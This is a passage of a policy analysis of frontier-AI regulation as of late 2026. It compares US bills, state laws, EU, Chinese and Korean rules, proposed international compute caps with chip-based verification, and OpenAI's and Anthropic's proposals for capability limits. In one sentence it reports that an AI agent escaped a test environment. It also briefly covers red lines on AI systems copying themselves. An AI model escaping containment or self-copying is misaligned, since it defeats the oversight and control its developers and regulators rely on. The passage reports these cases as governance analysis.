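On 19 November three House members announced the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These provisions are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the two proposals treat the states differently. Jacobs, a Democrat, calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, also wants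 to leave room for state safeguards. Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act the same day, so the July text is no longer its sponsors' latest position.

| Proposal | Text | Who checks the developer? | Can government stop a model? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Full discussion draft | Licensed private verifiers | No dedicated power | Laws on model development suspended for three years |
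| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Full bill, with later revisions | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Yes, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Laws on transparency, audits and incidents displaced, with no end date |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | None published by mid-September | Undecided | Yes, before release | Overridden |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Outline only | An outside body | Yes, in an emergency | Stronger state laws allowed |

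### What the companies asked for

Anthropic published a proposal in July 2025, a few months before California enacted SB 53. The proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction and harm from models acting on their own, and to publish a system card with each model. Developers that lied about their compliance would face penalties. It suggested possible thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital investment. Anthropic already did most of what it was asking Congress to require, so complying would take it little extra work, but its existing practice is also some evidence that the duties are feasible.

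OpenAI followed with a blueprint for federal law in June 2026. A critique from the same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), appears to address it. The plan the institute describes centres on a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before each release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. It also questions building a private industry of assessors from scratch for roughly five frontier laboratories, and thinks a government team might be faster and more independent. This is a good objection to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers too, although CAISI's informal reporting to the White House this year means that a government team's independence from the White House is also a concern.

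Neither company's plan would let an official refuse a release. Compulsory testing by government would still go beyond every American law in force.

### Should federal law displace state law?

One argument for preemption is that a chatbot released in one state is available in all of them. Obernolte wants a single standard to avoid what his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* calls a "patchwork" of state rules. The patchwork is not very bad so far, because the three state laws are so alike, but it could get worse if dozens more states adopted their own definitions. A federal law can also do things a state law can't, such as have officials with access to classified information judge weapons risks. The FRONTIER Act would keep the states involved in enforcement. Any state attorney general who opts in would receive the confidential incident reports and could sue for the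 federal fines, which would help if a federal administration preferred not to sue.

Opponents of preemption reply that the states have acted faster than Congress. The federal bills support this, because DLA Piper found that the June draft borrowed heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress had preempted state law in 2024, the draft would have had much less to borrow from. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to preemption and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had included protections for whistleblowers.

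The July text is much narrower than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive, because it falls outside all three areas. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York's governor removed from the RAISE Act, might also survive, even though it would be stricter than the rules the bill would displace.

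The narrowing won some people over. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill, according to a release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful, still saw flaws in its successor but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in an earlier release on the same site.

One flaw is that preemption has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while most of the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the three states would have to stop enforcing their frontier-model rules that day. Commerce would have until late August to set up a channel for incident reports, developers would not need a framework or an auditor until March 2028, and verifiers' assessments would start a year after the first licence. A developer that lost control of a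 model in the spring of 2027 might not have to tell any American government, unless the incident threatened someone's life. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state rule in force until the matching federal duty begins.

With that change, the FRONTIER Act would be a good exchange for most purposes. Its fines, definition of an incident and assessments are stronger than what the states would give up. The states would lose some coverage, since a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years needs a framework in California but would not need a federal one. They would also lose the ability to respond if the federal rules proved weak, and unlike the June draft, the bill sets no date for restoring that ability. The SAFE AI Act's approach avoids that loss but gives up whatever support a single standard would bring from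 industry and Republicans.

### After the midterm elections

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is now a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, had pressed House leaders to act. In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a summer committee session on AI to concentrate on child safety. In October, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee proposed another framework on catastrophic risk, and a House Democrat offered a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

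Drafting continued after the elections of 3 November, but any bill that has not passed both chambers and reached the president when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In late November, Beyer was still inviting comments on the SAFE AI Act, whose text had not yet been written, which suggests that its sponsors are aiming for the next Congress. A bill that passes will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, and in September he still opposed federal legislation.

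## 2025 to 2026: proposals for international limits

None of the bills in Congress would limit how capable a model may become, and no American law can stop a developer in Beijing from training one. Several proposals published since March 2025 try to address both problems through limits that governments would agree to apply everywhere. The proposals revive the idea behind Miotti and Wasil's 2023 worldwide cap, but they differ on how high the limit should be, and some don't specify who would enforce it.

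### A limit on total computation and a limit on speed

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the gravest dangers come from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under firm human control. To prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he proposes that countries hosting AI systems set two hard limits: 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any model's output, and 10^20 FLOP per second for the speed at which any model runs.

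The total includes the computation used to train a model, prepare its data and generate its answers, as well as the computation other models used to produce any outputs it learned from. A developer could not avoid the limit by training a model on a larger model's answers or by having a small model use more computation on each answer, which are both gaps in the American thresholds.

The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is high. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about two trillion operations per token, so the limit would allow about 50 million tokens a second across all copies working together. At that speed, a system working on a single answer would reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

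Both limits would rely on the chips. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, which a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could use to check on it remotely. For example, the governor could send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away. The governor could also license a fixed amount of computation at a time, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission. A developer that broke the rules would lose that permission. The chip could require signatures from several governors, so that no single company or country controlled whether it ran.

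Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low, and 10^27 was higher than any model's total when he wrote. He therefore also proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three dangerous properties. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, every company responsible could owe the full damages, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A judge could also order a dangerous training run to stop. Licences would follow once governments had set up regulators.

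Under Aguirre's proposal, governments could adjust both limits and might eventually allow some form of AGI, after scientists understood it much better and the public had taken part in the decision. The proposal is an essay rather than a treaty, so a country's right to withdraw would depend on any agreement governments signed.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Possible red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Governments would choose the red lines, the inspectors and the penalties. The deadline is now weeks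 away, and Britain is still seeking support for something much milder in 2027.

A red line also restricts conduct rather than capability. A ban on self-copying would permit an extremely powerful model as long as it did not copy itself, and the developer might not discover until after training that the model would copy itself.

Aguirre's institute organised a second statement in October, which tens of thousands of people signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported the work and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and stay in control. The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would verify compliance, what the penalties would be, or how to recognise a superintelligent system before someone has built it.

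### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most complete answer to those omissions came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that had welcomed the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with commentary on most of its articles. It has three compute thresholds:

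- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must report it in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data and wait for permission.

The top figure is the same as in Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 and a thousandth of Aguirre's. Unlike Miotti, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. Between 50 and 100 of these were already above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many have public weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. Miotti's text also counted only 32-bit operations, which left a loophole. Scher and colleagues avoid it by counting the total operations in whatever format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

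The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. Decisions would need consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, and its head could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, on site, so either country could block even fairly small projects in the other.

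The draft also restricts research, because a fixed limit on computation would permit more capable AI over time. The computation needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year, and a single invention can speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Members would ban research that advances general AI, and developers with permission for a larger training run could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

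Penalties would fall mainly on states. They would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a country's AI development, including by disabling its chips. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, even if a company is only training a large translation model. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but a commercial violation could lead to a military crisis.

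The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Lifting them would also require strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with measures to build confidence between governments.

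### Checking a compute limit

Regulators now have to trust developers' own figures for training compute. Scher and colleagues propose checking those figures by tracking the chips. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move any undeclared cluster to a declared site. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving chips and could destroy them only under supervision. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

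Large data centres are easy to find because they occupy huge buildings and draw enormous amounts of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The table applies their assumptions about chip speed (8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical maximum) to the two proposed limits.

| H100 chips in a hidden site | Could inspectors find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
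|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very difficult | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Almost certainly | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site that might escape detection could break the stricter limit in under two weeks. Aguirre's limit is much easier to police, since breaking it within a year or so would take tens of thousands of chips, but it would permit much more dangerous models. A government choosing between the two has to decide whether it is more worried about secret violations or about what developers could do legally.

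Inspectors must find the chips and also learn what the chips are doing, because a data centre that serves customers with an old model can use the same hardware to train a new one. Aguirre believes that current chips already have the features needed for a first version of remote control, similar to the locks that owners can activate on stolen phones. But Scher and colleagues expect features that could withstand a determined government to take another two to five years to develop, and they note that a chip's owner could refuse to install an update. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. Their caution seems justified, because a state with its own chip engineers has much more time and money than a phone thief.

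Progress in methods would undermine the checks as well as the limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls to a twenty-seventh in three years, and less than one chip could do what originally took 16. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable. They propose banning research mainly for this reason, but the ban is the hardest part to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. A government could hide a few dozen of those people much more easily than a data centre.

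### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026, leading developers began proposing limits themselves. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on a measure called perplexity and suggested using it to set common limits. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

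Perplexity indicates how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

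Under the proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could show adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and later limits would allow more capable models as safety methods improved. A loss limit would capture progress that a compute limit misses, because better training methods lower a model's loss. A commenter from METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred a loss limit to one based on compute alone for this reason.

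Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own scores. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Developers held back by a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

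Kaplan also noted that each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. A company close to a limit could easily make its model appear weaker by choosing less predictable code. A shared secret test would help, but someone independent would have to run it. Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism is a reason to develop the proposal further rather than drop it.

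The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence that OpenAI is serious about limits. But a voluntary limit might not last, because a company that ignored it would gain the advantage that the others gave up.

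Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their computing power. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it with access like that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators would fill the role of verifier, which OpenAI's plan lacks, though Anthropic has not proposed a numerical limit for them to enforce.

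### The Manchester Compact and existing international law

On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

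If governments took the first guardrail literally, it could limit capability, because a developer would have to stop before building a model that people could not monitor or interrupt. OpenAI suggests a similar test for its first threshold. But the announcement gives no method for measuring control and includes no penalty. G20 leaders usually issue declarations, which are not legally binding. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may show whether the compact will be any more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

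The Council of Europe's AI convention would be binding, but it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training or capability. It also exempts much of the work that the other proposals address. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the interests it protects. Each state can apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address the risks in another way.

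The convention requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those interests. This is the closest the convention comes to a red line, and a state that sees no such need doesn't have to prohibit anything. The convention sets no fines for developers, and a state can withdraw by giving notice. When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed no date for its entry into force.

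In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and writes reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments use the dialogue to exchange views. Neither body can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop work, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still help a future agreement, because governments will find it easier to accept a threshold if their own scientists agree on the evidence for it.

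### Rivalry, secret projects and lost benefits

Critics of an international limit usually object that the United States and China will not trust each other enough to accept one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. They argue that the agreement must therefore cover everyone. A government that believes nobody could control superintelligence gains nothing by building it first, and is safer if its rival holds back.

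That argument works only if both governments hold the belief. A leader who thinks their own scientists could control the system has a strong reason to continue, and a stronger one if the rival stops. Nothing in American policy so far suggests that the White House shares the institute's view, since Trump still opposed even domestic legislation in September.

Scher and colleagues cite two treaties as precedents for rivals accepting painful limits. Under the naval treaty of 1922, the leading powers scrapped dozens of warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to withdraw more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. They add that a precedent shows such a deal is possible but doesn't show that it will work. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures,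 but the institute believes it would not survive even one superintelligence built in secret.

Secret projects are therefore a more serious problem for this agreement than for most arms treaties. Scher and colleagues reply that a hidden project would be short of chips, staff and new methods all at once, so running one would be harder than it looks from the table of chips alone. But their proposal lets existing data centres stay open, so a country that decided to break the agreement openly would already have what it needed. They considered destroying the chips, which might force such a country to spend a decade rebuilding, but rejected this to preserve the benefits of existing models.

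Another objection is that a limit would delay cures and discoveries. Aguirre answers that narrow tools can provide most of what people want. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would take longer but argues that nearly everyone could still benefit from them later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. However, people who are seriously ill now may not live long enough to benefit. The case for narrow tools has also weakened since 2025, because general models have begun to solve open mathematical problems that nobody built them to solve.

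How much delay is worth accepting depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Most respondents put it below 10%. A much smaller probability could still justify strong measures, but it would weaken the case for choosing a ban lasting decades over a shorter pause or a higher limit.

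The agreement would also give governments new powers over computing and scientists, which an authoritarian state could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is clearly the greater danger to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it is coming would see the agreement as decades of surveillance to prevent something that might never have happened.

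## December 2026: which proposals are already law and which go further

No government has agreed to an international limit on AI capability, but many of the milder proposals made since 2023 are now law somewhere. The table compares seven sets of rules and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, on the same six questions.

| | Who is covered? | Which harms count? | What must the developer do? | Who checks? | What is the penalty? | Can government stop a model? |
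|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Providers of general-purpose models; heaviest duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | Systemic risk, including large-scale manipulation | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, once it is on the market |
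| **California** | Developers above 10^26 operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each model, report incidents | State officials, using the company's documents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| **New York** (from January 2027) | As California | As California | As California, and register | An office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
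| **Illinois** (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | As California | As New York, and hire an auditor every year | Independent auditor; state officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| **South Korea** | State-of-the-art systems of at least 10^26 FLOP with broad effects; also high-impact uses | Harm to life, physical safety or basic rights | Assess and reduce risks, send the results to the ministry | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after defying an order | Only to correct a breach |
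| **China** | Generative AI services open to the public | Mainly illegal content | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension; fines under other laws | Yes |
| **US federal order** (June 2026) | Volunteers whose model the NSA designates | Cyberattacks | Nothing; may offer up to 30 days of access | NSA and other agencies | None | No |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Close to California's | Publish a report on each model, report incidents; larger firms need a framework and an audit | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest firms; Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying a stop order | Yes, for 45 days, then 90 at a time |

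The federal row describes President Trump's order. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their training runs, but that requirement no longer exists.

Small changes of wording can alter which harms count. California's law covers a model that gives "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act covers any help that is not publicly available, and adds cyber weapons. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, was broader in another way because it did not require the deaths to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a model helped a hundred poisoners who each killed one person, that draft would arguably have counted all hundred deaths together. California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which restored the single-incident condition, would probably treat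 each death as a separate incident.

### What published comparisons found

CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were state bills: the three that became law, California's vetoed SB 1047, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 proposal. For each text, CSIS recorded the duties, who had to carry them out and the harms it addressed.

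All nine texts call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal call for security measures, and seven protect whistleblowers. The texts disagree about who has duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how bad an outcome has to be. CSIS concludes that they agree on how to govern a model but not on what to govern.

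CSIS calls the shared duties an emerging global baseline, which is too strong. Two-thirds of the nine texts in its sample are American state legislation, and none comes from China, South Korea or Japan. CSIS also describes how the later bills shifted towards SB 53 once California had settled on it, and found that some of the same people were involved in more than one jurisdiction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote California's expert report and was vice-chair of another of the code's groups. CSIS concludes, persuasively, that the texts evolved together and that Europe did not simply export its rules. This also means that the texts are not nine independent judgements about what works.

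The study is also more reliable on whether a duty exists than on how demanding it is. For example, it counts the EU's code as protecting whistleblowers, although the code only lists some basic measures as examples of a healthy risk culture. And it gives the usual deadline for reporting an incident in Illinois as 15 days, but the act that the state's General Assembly passed allows 72 hours.

Prabhakar and colleagues take a broader approach, scoring the official AI policies of seven countries and the EU as of 15 August 2026. For each criterion, a scorer must choose the description that fits from an ordered list and cite the provision that supports the choice. The scores cover everything a government has published, including strategies and guidance, because its best-known law can be misleading. For example, the US federal row in the table is nearly empty, yet three states have binding laws on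 frontier models. The scores measure only what the documents provide, and the method deliberately does not estimate whether anyone enforces them.

Databases that tag laws by theme have a similar limit. AGORA, for example, tags SB 53 with 16 governance strategies and two incentives for compliance, though a second editor had not yet checked the tags. Such tags help readers find laws that mention audits, but they don't show whether the audits are required, and SB 53's is optional.

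### Measures that are law in at least one jurisdiction

California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York will do so from January 2027 and Illinois a year later. In the EU, the duty to write a framework comes from the code of practice, so it applies only to companies that signed it. The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce risks, and South Korea's law is similar. Publishing a framework is therefore one of the few requirements where American states have gone further than the AI Act.

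Incident reporting requirements are in force in the EU and California, and they take effect in New York and Illinois in January. These laws define an incident so differently that a company could have to report an event in the EU but not in any of the three states.

California and the EU also protect whistleblowers, and Illinois will from January 2027. The EU relies on an older directive, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Fine in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. California's special protections are for safety staff only, though that group is slightly larger than it first appears because the whistleblower chapter covers a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models and counts a theft of model weights as an incident if it damages property. The reporting chapter counts such a theft only if it causes death or injury.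 New York dropped its protections before its law was final, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

Only Illinois has a law requiring independent audits, and no company there needs an auditor until 2028. The requirement still counts as law because the legislature has fixed the date and the penalty. Michigan's pending bill would also require audits, but CSIS warns that the bill could lose this requirement, as California's did in 2025 between a July amendment and the final text.

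The European Commission has had the power to restrict or recall a model since August. China's regulator can also close a service, but mainly because of the content it produces. The Commission's power is the only one in the table that is both in force and aimed at large-scale harm from a model's capabilities. CSIS wrote in mid-2026 that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model that April, but this has since changed in the EU.

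### Measures that are law only in part

No law requires an AI model to pass a test for catastrophic risk before release, which is what campaigners want. Chinese officials test chatbots before the public can use them, but they judge them on content. American and British officials test models for weapons and hacking risks, though developers can decline. The EU's AI Office can insist on evaluating a model, but the company can release it without waiting for the evaluation. Gluck points out that neither California's law nor New York's requires any specific test.

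Duties on internal use are further along. All three state laws make large developers explain how they manage the risks from internal use and send officials regular summaries of "any" assessment of those risks. New York and Illinois are slightly stricter than California, because a company there needs officials' agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require a summary of "an" assessment, which seems to oblige the company to make one. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend internal use, a power that no law in the table clearly gives. It is still unsettled whether the EU's rules cover a model that never goes on sale.

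Checks on who rents computing power barely belong in this group, because they have a legal basis but are not required. Trump's 2021 order on the subject still stands, but the Commerce Department had not finished its rule on foreign cloud customers when Biden left office, and an unfinished rule does not bind cloud companies. None of the three state laws included SB 1047's version of the checks.

### Measures that are law nowhere on grounds of catastrophic risk

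No government licenses the training or release of AI models to prevent a catastrophe. China's review before release works much like a licence but has a different purpose. The New York and Illinois laws are worded almost like licensing laws, since from January a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. But neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. Either state could amend its law to turn the disclosure requirement into a licence, which would probably be easier than creating a licensing system from scratch.

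No developer has to prove that a model is safe before training it. The nearest equivalent is the EU code's written justification of a model's remaining risk, which no outsider has to approve. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge the largest developers against a standard set by law, but a developer would not need a favourable judgement before training or releasing a model.

No jurisdiction has enacted a compute cap either. All the compute thresholds in the table determine who has duties, and a company that meets them may train a model of any size. The Council of Europe's AI convention is meant to be binding, but it doesn't limit training or capability.

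SB 1047's shutdown requirement and the proposed bans on unreasonably risky releases in California and New York also go further than current law, although legislators have voted for them. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and the EU's negotiators never considered one. The closest thing to a release ban is in the EU's code, where companies promise not to release a model whose risk they themselves find unacceptable.

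### Developer A: a large company whose weights are stolen

Suppose Developer A has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company earns $2 billion a year, has spent $4 billion on AI over three years, and offers a chatbot in every jurisdiction in the table. At 9 a.m. on 11 January 2027, it discovers that hackers have copied the model's weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

- **EU:** If A signed the code's safety chapter, it must tell the AI Office by 16 January. If it did not, the Act requires a report "without undue delay", but only of a serious incident. The Act defines those by their results, so A could argue that a theft without visible harm is not one.
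- **California, New York and Illinois:** A does not have to report the theft, because all three laws count stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results.
- **South Korea:** Assuming A's model meets the conditions about technology and effects, A must have a system for responding to safety accidents and send the ministry the results of its safety work. The AI Basic Act's safety article sets no deadline for reporting a theft.
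- **China:** The rules on generative AI require reports of illegal content and do not address stolen weights. Any duty to report would have to come from general cybersecurity law.
- **US federal order:** A owes nothing.

If the thieves later used the model to disable a hospital and a patient died, A would have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. But these periods begin only when A has learned enough, and A may never find out that the attackers used its model. The states' 24-hour rule for emergencies applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death, and a theft is not such an incident until someone has been hurt. On a literal reading, A could know that an attack was hours away and have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

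A might still face a penalty for poor security. Its published framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, and if A failed to follow the framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The EU could fine A up to $60 million, which is 3% of its turnover, for failing to protect the model adequately. The attorney general would probably need a tip-off, and California and Illinois would protect a member of A's safety team from dismissal for providing one.

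Under the FRONTIER Act, A would be in the middle tier. It would have to report the theft by 9 a.m. on 14 January, even if no one had been hurt, and would have 24 hours to alert the police if lives were at immediate risk. Reporting ten days late could cost A $10 million. The Great American AI Act also dropped the injury condition, but would have given A until 26 January. SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act would both have required a report within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of serious harm. For this case, the new federal bills mostly restore a reporting requirement that state legislators had written and then lost.

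The Commission could take A's model off the European market, and Chinese officials could close its chatbot in China. South Korea's ministry could order A to correct a breach. The three states could only sue for money. The US Commerce Department might try sending A an export-control letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

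None of these powers would reach the thieves. A recall would hurt A's customers while the stolen copy kept running elsewhere. An early report would be more useful, because it gives hospitals, banks and intelligence services time to prepare. Good security before the theft would be better still, so the proposals that apply before training would add the most. A licence like the one Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023 could depend on A's security, and SB 1047 would have required protection against well-resourced hackers before training began. An affirmative safety rule would require A to prove much more than that, and A might never be able to.

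A's training used less than a third of Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP, though his total also counts the computation used to prepare data and answer questions. The chip locks he proposes could help after the theft, since a thief who needed permission to use large numbers of chips would struggle to run the model at scale. The cap of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would have prevented the theft by forbidding the model, whose training used 300 times that much computation.

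### Developer B: a smaller company in the gap between thresholds

Developer B has a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $100 million a year. The model's training compute is five times the EU's threshold and half the American one.

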